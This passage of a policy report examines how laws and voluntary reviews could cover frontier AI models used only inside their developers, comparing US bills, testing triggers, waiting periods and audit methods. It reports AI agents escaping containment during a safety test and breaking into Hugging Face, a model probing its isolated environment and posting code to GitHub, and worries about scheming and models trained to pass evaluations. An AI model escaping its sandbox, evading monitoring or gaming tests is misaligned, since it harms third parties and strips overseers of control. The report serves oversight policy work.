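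A smaller METR review from October had less access but more openness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report, so the reviewers could not check the company's account against its systems. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

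### The value and limits of voluntary review

These exercises gave outsiders more information about internal models than any of the state laws guarantees, because METR worked with the models and questioned employees. Its researchers could also change their methods between exercises without waiting for a legislature to act. A company may be more willing to share an embarrassing incident with an evaluator it has chosen than with an official who can fine it.

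Companies can also refuse a review, and they negotiate the terms when they agree to one. OpenAI restricted the dates that outside investigators could examine after the Hugging Face break-in. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies provide access to and free use of their models. An evaluator that needs companies to agree to future reviews has some reason to avoid offending them. METR has been willing to question Anthropic's threshold, which suggests that this pressure is manageable, though it would be harder to resist if a disagreement threatened a major launch.

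A company can also rewrite the policy that reviewers judge it by. Anthropic lists five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect between February and July 2026. The first of these dropped a promise to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The August Risk Report then listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent changes can be made in good faith, since an old threshold can become meaningless as models improve. Anthropic also publishes each version with the changes marked, and its board must approve the changes. But a reviewer who finds a model close to a threshold cannot be sure that the threshold will be the same at the next review.

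State law offers limited protection against such changes. California requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic says it handles the requirements of such laws in separate compliance documents. Breaking a promise about internal models that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy might therefore not violate that requirement. The policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic follows its main procedures. Anthropic commissions the review, which does not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe.

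## Bills in the US Congress

Congress could require every frontier developer in the country to allow examination of its internal models, which voluntary reviews like METR's cannot do. Members have made four main proposals since September 2025, but none has become law. The proposals differ most in when a developer's duties begin, and therefore in how they treat a model the developer never releases.

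| Proposal | What triggers the main duties | Tested if never released? | Reported? | Internal use blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developing a system with more than 10^26 training operations | Yes, if officials know of it | Only on request | No |
| MONITOR Act | Seeking to release a model | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Being a frontier developer, with duties that vary by size | Possibly | Probably, after a serious incident | Possibly |
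| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment | Yes, before staff use | Yes | Probably, in an emergency |

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the oldest of the four bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving their operators or getting around shutdown mechanisms.

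The bill covers anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a system above the 10^26 threshold "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company can qualify as soon as it takes steps to start a training run. Covered developers must take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not they release the system. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and used only by staff in California to improve a chatbot sold across the country. Its developer would probably have to take part because, according to Kwon and Casper, such internal research could arguably count as use in commerce.

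The bill also bans developers from deploying an advanced system until they have met these duties. But it defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban cannot stop a company from using Heron internally. Kwon and Casper conclude that it provides no enforcement mechanism for systems that stay inside the company.

That is true of the ban on deploying Heron, but the bill also sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for a developer that refuses to take part or hand over materials, whether or not it deploys anything. Hiding an internal model for a year would therefore cost at least $365 million. The ban also depends on whether the developer as a whole has complied, so a company that withheld materials on Heron could not lawfully release its other advanced systems either. This would be a serious threat to OpenAI or Anthropic, though not to a company that sells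 nothing.

The bill would require developers to cooperate with the tests, but not to pass them. The department would send the developer a report and recommend ways to contain the model, but the developer could release the model or keep using it regardless of the findings. The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers the Hugging Face break-in, because it counts a system operating beyond its intended scope as a loss of control. However, the bill would not require developers to report such incidents unprompted.

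*Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, objects that the duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, creates "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also points out that the bill provides no new funding. Funding matters because, as Kwon and Casper note, such a programme needs secure facilities, technical experts and ways to protect trade secrets. A department that held several companies' model weights without good security would be an obvious target for thieves.

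### The circular problem of asking for information

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding information from it, checking its compliance and penalising any violations. Kwon and Casper point out that this sequence does not work for internal models. Officials need to know how much computing power a company used in training to determine whether the Risk Evaluation Act covers it, but they can demand that figure only from companies the act covers.

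Officials can see a released model on the market and start asking questions about it. Kwon and Casper argue that under this bill, a company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the law for years, and officials would find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the system. The daily fine would therefore deter a company only if it expected to be caught.

The problem is less severe for companies that already sell frontier models. The department could reasonably assume that the act covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ask each of them for a list of every system above the threshold. The bill lets it request information "necessary to carry out the program", which seems broad enough to include such a list. A company could still leave a model off the list, but lying to a federal department is riskier than keeping quiet. The circular problem is worst for a well-funded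 company that has never released a frontier model, because officials might not know to ask it anything. Registration rules like those in New York and Illinois identify developers but not their internal models.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations by independent verification organisations and could block dangerous models.

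A company with no plans to release a model would have no reason to apply for a licence, so the licensing process would probably never lead to a test. If the company did apply and the regulator refused, customers would not get the model, but staff could keep using it unless the power to block dangerous models extends to internal use. Slow or unpredictable licensing might encourage companies to keep their best models in-house, which Apollo Research already expected them to do for commercial reasons.

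This is a little surprising, given Schiff's reasons for wanting a law. In September, Schiff (2026) warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He argued that Congress had failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves, and he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Such monitors could see an internal model long before anyone applied to release it, so a bill that gave them access throughout development would go well beyond requiring a licence for release.

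Hashim and colleagues also see the MONITOR Act as formalising what the Trump administration already does. So far the administration has relied on companies agreeing to its requests, but Schiff's bill would require them to comply, at least for models they wanted to release.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and most of the argument over it concerned this effect on the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that the override made it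 "net-negative as written". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The override was a particular problem for internal models, because state laws contain the only binding US rules that mention internal use. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than those laws in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an event could count without causing actual harm, so a developer might have had to report a model that escaped its control and injured nobody. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The draft also defined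 a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue, which would have excluded a research company with few sales.

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a framework for both development and deployment. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties, which vary with a developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and ongoing risk assessments. Obernolte wanted rules that would keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

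According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, this version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The government could in principle have used that power to stop work on a model with no launch date. The bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models in response to the break-in. Those rules could have applied while OpenAI was still testing its prototype, whereas a release licence would not have.

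Trahan has since revised the bill so it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the least prescriptive of the three 2026 proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would evaluate models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

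Those evaluators could examine an internal-only model if they assess whole companies, but not if they assess only models approaching release. In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues mention testing before internal deployment only for the SAFE AI Act. If the revised bill still requires incident reports, as the July version did, but leaves evaluation until release, officials would first hear of an internal-only model after it had caused an incident.

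### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four that clearly requires testing before internal deployment. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and later a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Heron's developer would therefore have to let them test the model before staff began using it, even with no plans to sell it.

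The sponsors' reasons also apply to internal use. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies. Maloy wants developers to show they have done the necessary work before their systems "go into wide use", and wants outsiders to check it.

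The bill is less clear about what happens if Heron fails. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but that would not affect a model nobody planned to release. The emergency power may be more useful, because Jacobs' office describes it as authority to "stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger and does not mention whether they are on sale. The bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations.

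CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that now tests models by agreement, would gain powers over their development. It could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, limit the inputs to that growth, or "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which none of the other proposals addresses so directly.

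A limit on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce, because estimates of progress can vary as widely as METR's did at Anthropic. A company could be within the limit by one measure and far over it by another. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but they would not cover gains from better algorithms.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant, even though OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Liability would apply only after the damage, but the prospect of paying for it would give companies a reason to contain their models more carefully.

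The bill's largest weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, those measures would not start until about June 2028. As Kwon and Casper note, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of having "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". If OpenAI met that goal, it could automate its research before the bill's non-emergency rules on automation took effect.

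### Anthropic's alternative and the safety groups' demands

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would periodically assess each company and its models, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about any such risk. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.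 An Anthropic spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. For internal models, the draft has some advantages over a licence. Periodic evaluations do not depend on a launch date, and the power to block "use" could reach a model that only staff can access. But the threshold is so high that the government probably could not have stopped OpenAI's prototype, because nobody could easily have shown an imminent risk of harm on that scale before the break-in.

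Safety and consumer groups want a law much closer to the SAFE AI Act. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", and wanted states to stay free to pass stronger laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave states that freedom but would not set binding government standards.

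### Where the bills stand

The Risk Evaluation Act has made no visible progress since the day Hawley introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). The House was more active in 2026, but none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Schiff's bill is days old, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. When the sponsors published its outline, Beyer said they were still seeking expert advice on the text.

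The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Hawley, Schiff and Trahan would have to introduce their bills again, while the SAFE AI Act's sponsors could start in the next Congress. Democrats take control in January, which should help bills with Democratic sponsors get hearings. To become law, a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

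## What covering internal-only models would require

Kwon and Casper found the same three gaps in the EU AI Act, the laws of California and New York, and the Risk Evaluation Act in Congress. The rules often leave unclear whether they cover a model that only its developer uses. Assessments happen at set moments, although internal models keep changing. Regulators also have no independent way to learn which internal models exist. Kwon and Casper cite *Managing risks from internal AI systems* (2025), by Acharya and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as earlier work on such gaps.

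Kwon and Casper argue that lawmakers could close the gaps without a new kind of regulation. They say companies should take the same safety and security measures for comparable internal models that they already take for the models they sell. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) also wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

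Internal use has no starting point as clear as release, so legislators would have to choose one. They would also have to decide who must be told about a model, what testers examine, how often they repeat the tests, and how anyone would discover a violation.

### Choosing a trigger

Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, follows this timetable in 2027 and never releases the model:

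- 4 January: pre-training starts and runs for 100 days at a steady pace, using 2 × 10^26 operations
- 30 April: all training ends
- 10 May: 12 researchers start using Heron to write code
- 24 May: the company lets Heron start training runs by itself
- 1 July: all 3,000 employees get access

At that pace, Heron passes 10^26 operations after 50 days. Assume also that by 22 March it can break into well-defended networks, but that this shows only if somebody tests for it. The possible triggers then fire on very different dates:

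| Trigger | When it fires | What is happening by then |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | 23 February | Pre-training is half finished |
| A test finds a dangerous capability | 22 March if the company tests snapshots, 3 May if it tests only the finished model | Heron is in training, or finished but unused |
| First internal use | 10 May | 12 people start using Heron |
| Permission to start training runs | 24 May | The same 12 people are using it |
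| More than 500 users | 1 July | Staff have used Heron for 52 days |
| Release | Never | |

Training compute is the earliest trigger and the easiest to check. A law could even require notice before 4 January. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A compute trigger would not have separated the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the same size.

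Kwon and Casper suggest another mechanical trigger, under which a company would have to comply once the total computing power it had spent on running a model after training passed a set limit. A company would find this harder to evade than a definition of "deployment". If Heron's 12 researchers each directed a thousand agents, they would reach such a limit long before the company had 500 users. The weakness is that a thousand agents correcting spelling would reach the limit as fast as a thousand agents probing a network.

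A capability trigger is the one most closely tied to the danger, but it depends on somebody running the right test. Heron's developer could learn of the hacking skill on 22 March or six weeks later, depending on when it tested for it. Kwon and Casper also warn that companies might train models to pass the evaluations. METR has asked for better forecasts of a model's capabilities before training, which would let a regulator prepare before there was anything to test.

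First internal use is easy to understand, but a company can dispute when it happens. Heron's 12 researchers are doing useful work with the model on 10 May, but they are also finding out how well it works, so the company could call the whole period a test. Kwon and Casper therefore suggest looking at what a model does, whatever its developer calls the activity. A duty could apply once the company relies on the model's work, connects the model to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria fit the risk well, but a regulator would have to take the company's word for most of the facts.

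The number of users is the least useful trigger in this example. A fixed number would be clearer than the state laws' phrase "extensively internally," but it would be reached more than five weeks after Heron gained the power to start training runs. Brinton notes in *If it's not safe for the public* that METR dated Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. That date is convenient for comparing models over time, but it would be late for a safety test.

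A trigger based on permissions would apply when a model gains new ways to affect the world. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine each such change before it is made, including giving a system tools or internet access, or making it available to staff. This suits the risk of losing control of an agent, but it does little to stop an employee from getting advice on making a weapon from a helpful-only model, which needs no special permissions to answer.

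A workable law would probably combine several triggers. For Heron, it could require the company to give notice before pre-training, with a test before 10 May and another before 24 May. Kwon and Casper warn that broad criteria could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. A high compute threshold for the whole scheme would answer much of that objection, because universities and most start-ups never train a model of Heron's size. It would not help safety researchers at a large developer, who may need to change a model's permissions several times a week. Tests of those changes would have to be quick, or the law would have to let the researchers work within limits that a tester had approved in advance.

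### Who has to hear about the model

Officials can only ask about models they know exist, so a law would need to make companies disclose their internal models. It could go further than registration in New York and Illinois by requiring each developer to list every model above the threshold, with its capabilities and internal uses, and to add each new model before training starts.

Stix and colleagues recommend that the company complete a more detailed document, a system card, before internal deployment. System cards normally accompany a release and describe a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. This one would go only to selected staff and the relevant government agencies. Stix and colleagues also want companies and governments to plan together for emergencies that get past the usual safeguards, which is hard to do if the government doesn't know about the model beforehand.

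Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, and they suggest that a company could get access to energy and help with security in return for telling the government about its internal systems. This might persuade a company with nothing to hide, but it would be less likely to persuade one that had just found something embarrassing, so a law would still need to require disclosure.

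Kwon and Casper propose building on California's confidential quarterly summaries. Companies would also send the test data and explain their methods, the state would define what counts as an adequate assessment, and reporting certain capabilities would trigger further steps. They respond to the worry about leaks by saying that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug makers already handle commercial secrets. A regulator could also reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive results at the company and leaving them there.

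### Which version to test

Heron's testers would need the version with the fewest safeguards, as the UK institute's testers do. They would also need the complete internal set-up, including its tools, permissions and monitoring, to judge how likely Heron is to do harm in practice. Heron may pose little risk in an isolated environment even if it is skilled at hacking, but with an administrator's password it may pose a serious risk even if its skills are modest.

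Testing one model at a time may also miss some behavior. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems can call on other AI systems, and that a group of them may behave in ways that no member does alone. The Hugging Face break-in supports this. Testers would therefore need to run several copies of a model together when staff use it that way.

Stix and colleagues want companies to check for scheming before internal use, and to test whether their controls would work if the model did scheme. Testers may need to do more than converse with the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access gives them a limited view of the calculations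 inside the model. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the development documents.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that testers need more than black-box access to uncover hidden risks. The argument is stronger for an internal-only model than for a released one, because the millions of people who use a public chatbot may eventually find a fault that testers missed, but nobody outside the company will be able to find one in Heron.

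### When to test again

A company may split an internal model into several variants for different teams, and each may change daily. If Heron's score on a measure of hacking skill rose by 1% a day, it would be about 35% higher after 30 days. If a rule only required companies to check whether each change was material, they could miss this increase completely. They would catch it by comparing every new version with the last one that testers examined.

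A law could also set fixed dates for new tests or name events that require one. Kwon and Casper suggest newly demonstrated capabilities, new high-stakes uses and patterns of worrying incidents as triggers. Fixed dates are easier to enforce, but tests triggered by events follow changes in risk more closely. A law could use both, so that a company that overlooked or concealed an event would still have to test on the next fixed date.

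Some failures appear only after a model has been working for a long time. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one and used it to post code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI found failures during limited internal use that earlier tests had missed, and it paused access while it built new tests. This model would probably have passed a test before first use, so a rule also needs to require some form of checking while staff use the model.

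Kwon and Casper describe several forms of continuing oversight. Companies could keep records of every change, evaluation and incident for auditors to read. Inspectors could visit from time to time, and automated tools could monitor a system as it runs. Each adds cost and needs people who can understand the findings.

Qualified evaluators are scarce. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in the two years to 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and a single developer could produce that many versions of an internal model in a month. The EU's evaluation unit is also small. Governments could not test every version, so companies would have to run most of the repeat tests themselves while officials checked a sample. Officials would need to choose that sample unpredictably so that companies could not prepare the versions they expected to be checked.

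### A fixed wait before staff use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post of 11 November on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simpler rule, under which a company would have to test a new model for safety for a minimum period before using it internally for anything else. The period would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because problems that involve memory, long tasks or groups of agents take longer to find.

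Under this proposal, a developer regularly saves versions of a model during training. For each version, it sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can use it to detect whether the company later substitutes a different version. The clock for each version starts when the auditor receives its hash, and the developer can keep training the model in the meantime. annawang considered blocking further training as well, but decided this would encourage developers to save fewer versions for testing.

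The wait applies to a whole family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Because that point of comparison stays fixed, slow daily gains like those in the Heron example would eventually trigger the wait. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt, which keeps harmless models out of the scheme. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that only a newly corrected one can counter. A standards body or legislature then confirms or cancels the permission.

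If Heron's developer filed the hash of the final version on 30 April, a 10-day wait would end on 10 May, the day its researchers planned to start using it anyway. A 90-day wait would delay them until 29 July. If the developer then fine-tuned Heron every day, each new version would need its own wait, and staff would always work with a version at least as old as the waiting period.

Ten days is much longer than the 24-hour review that Anthropic held for Mythos Preview, but short for outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active evaluation. It also quotes AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard under which "substantially novel systems" often need at least 20 business days. Testing earlier versions during training could make up some of the difference,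 if those versions behaved enough like the final one.

The proposal leaves several questions open. Somebody has to decide what "substantially more capable" means, and the developer makes the first judgement. The proposal calls for a penalty for a developer that wrongly claims its model is not covered, but does not specify the penalty. The hash identifies only the weights, so Heron's permission to start training runs on 24 May would not restart the waiting period. If that period is just a fixed number of days, it ends whatever the tests find, and a separate rule would be needed for models that fail.

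Because of the exemption for safety testing, a waiting period of any length would still have allowed the safety test during which OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A law with a waiting period would therefore also need rules on containment during the wait.

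Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on the speed of automated AI research, and a managed pace for the whole field. Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research, and that Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

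Amodei wants the wait to stop automated research from accelerating out of control. Gould and Bostock doubt that it would slow progress much, because companies would keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The exact figures depend on one speculative model of AI progress, but the argument about companies using their previous model is sound.

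The same reason weakens the common objection that waiting periods would delay safety research. During the wait, safety researchers could test Heron but could not use it as an assistant for other work. They could still use its predecessor for that. If this slows the company's other researchers only a little, it should slow the safety team only a little too.

### Alternatives to a wait

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag, under which only models trained at least nine months ago could help with AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare such lags with a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. They tentatively judge the cap about as good or slightly better, and would prefer to combine the two. The cap would slow research at once, while a lag's effect would build over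 time. But a cap alone would let a company use a dangerous new model on the day it finished training, so it would do less than a lag to address untested internal use.

Another group of proposals would remove the gap between internal and public models. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. In addition to Amodei's wait, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require companies to make a model public for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. Outsiders could then study the models that help build the next generation.

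These rules would create a hard choice when a model is dangerous to release. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had to either release Mythos Preview despite its hacking skills or stop using it for research on its successor. Brinton responds that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for AI research. That is plausible for a model that might escape its developer's control, but much less so for one whose main danger is that criminals would use it. A company eager to continue its research might also release a model too early.

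*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act could make this problem worse if its powers covered only release.

Finally, a law could stop work until auditors had read and approved the company's safety case. Unlike a fixed wait, this would make continuing depend on the test results. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. Westover adds that blocking dangerous deployments does not prevent the theft of a company's research. These are good reasons not to rely on approval alone, but weaker reasons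 to let staff use a model that has plainly failed a test, because an auditor can often recognise a bad safety case without being able to define a good one.

### Letting outsiders in without helping thieves

Every outsider with access to a model gives thieves another possible way to steal it, and an internal-only model may be more valuable to them than any model on sale. Kwon and Casper list the protections such a model needs, including computers cut off from the internet, strict limits on access, and checks on staff and suppliers. They also note that companies racing to use a model first have a strong incentive to skimp on these protections.

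Hurel and colleagues worked with 39 experts to find out how outside testing can go wrong. A tester's access could let someone steal the model, rebuild its abilities from its answers, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. Testers might also expose information by accident, have their passwords stolen, or keep access after their work ends. Hurel and colleagues match these risks to six kinds of access, from asking a model questions to using the computers it runs on.

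They recommend measures familiar from other security work. Testers should get only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and both sides should plan as if an attacker were already inside. In Heron's case, the testers could work at the company's offices on its machines, so that the weights never left the building. The project, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and researchers, not government regulators. Officials with legal powers would need additional rules, because a company cannot use a contract to limit what the state may demand.

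*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how developers' and evaluators' needs for secrecy can conflict. A developer wants to protect its weights, while an evaluator may want to hide its test questions, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. Running the tests on the developer's machines protects the weights but may expose the questions. One partial solution is for evaluators to use new questions each time and assume that the developer has seen the old ones.

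Embedded evaluators would avoid some of these difficulties. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company to have access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see a new model on the day staff received it, as METR's researcher could while working inside Anthropic, and learn about changes that no formal report would mention. That access would also make them attractive targets for spies, and they would need the same background checks and monitoring as staff. The company could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding unless a law guaranteed the evaluator's post.

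### Checking compliance

A company that lets testers in could still show them the wrong model. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders cannot confirm that the system they inspect is the one the company uses. She contrasts this with operating systems, whose components now often have hashes that others can check. An auditor with Heron's hash could visit the data centre and check it against the weights in use. That would expose a substitution, but not a second model running on computers the auditor never saw.

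Detecting an undeclared model is harder. Kwon and Casper observe that whistleblowers may be the only reliable source, so a law would need to protect every employee or contractor who reported such a model, which SB 53 does not do. Auditors could also compare a company's records with its use of computing power and, if the declared models accounted for only half of it, ask what the rest was used for.

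Stix and colleagues recommend that each company have an Internal Deployment Team to monitor how staff and systems use a model, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise the decisions. These bodies would produce the records that an auditor needs and could act faster than any government. They could not replace an outside check, because their members would work for the company or owe their positions to it.

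Penalties also have to work on companies that sell nothing. Kwon and Casper suggest fines in proportion to revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal system. Only personal liability would have much effect on a research company with investors and no customers. Holding an executive liable would still depend on proving that they knew the truth, which is another reason to require detailed records.

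### Nuclear plants, drug trials and pathogens

Governments already supervise some dangerous work long before anyone sells a product. US regulators see the plans for a drug trial before it starts, and US nuclear inspectors can follow monitoring data from plants in real time.

The nuclear comparison supports embedded evaluators, but it fails in two ways. A reactor stays in one place, whereas a company can copy a model to another data centre in hours. Reactor inspectors can also check instrument readings against agreed safe limits, which AI evaluators don't have. Kwon and Casper note that it may be hard even to define the boundaries of an internal AI system when it can call on other models and rewrite the code they depend on.

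Drug trials are a useful model for widening access in stages. A drug company starts with a few volunteers and moves to larger groups if the results are good, much as Heron goes from 12 users to 3,000. A similar rule for AI could require the developer to file a plan before 10 May stating what it would measure and what results would make it stop. But a drug stays the same throughout its trials, while Heron might change every day. Trial volunteers have also agreed to take a risk, unlike victims of an escaped agent such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test.

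Stix and colleagues also examined rules for experimental aircraft, medical devices, new chemicals, pesticides, and dangerous pathogens and toxins. They gave most attention to the last three because the harm these can cause most resembles harm from AI in its speed, scale and irreversibility. A laboratory can endanger the public with a virus it never intends to sell, so the rules cover who may handle it and under what conditions. Stix and colleagues recommend similar limits for advanced AI, with each employee's level of access depending on need and possibly on a security clearance. The comparison is weaker on the burden of restricting access. A laboratory loses little by keeping a virus in a freezer, but an AI company builds a model so that its staff can use it all day.

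### Moving abroad and competition with China

A company could easily avoid rules that apply only where its staff use a model. Heron's developer, for example, could switch off access in Dublin. It would be much harder to move out of reach of rules that apply in the country where the company has its headquarters, most of its researchers and its data centres, so most leading developers would find a US federal law difficult to escape.

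Competition with foreign developers is a more serious objection. Amodei opposes a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants an international agreement because he thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. Such an agreement would be difficult to check at present. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that the technical tools for checking what data centres are doing are not ready. Governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

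How much this objection matters depends on the rule. A nine-month lag at US companies could use up much of their lead, and even a 90-day wait would hurt them if Chinese developers were close behind. Telling a regulator about Heron before 4 January would take its developer a few hours of paperwork, and ten days of testing between 30 April and 10 May would not delay its researchers.
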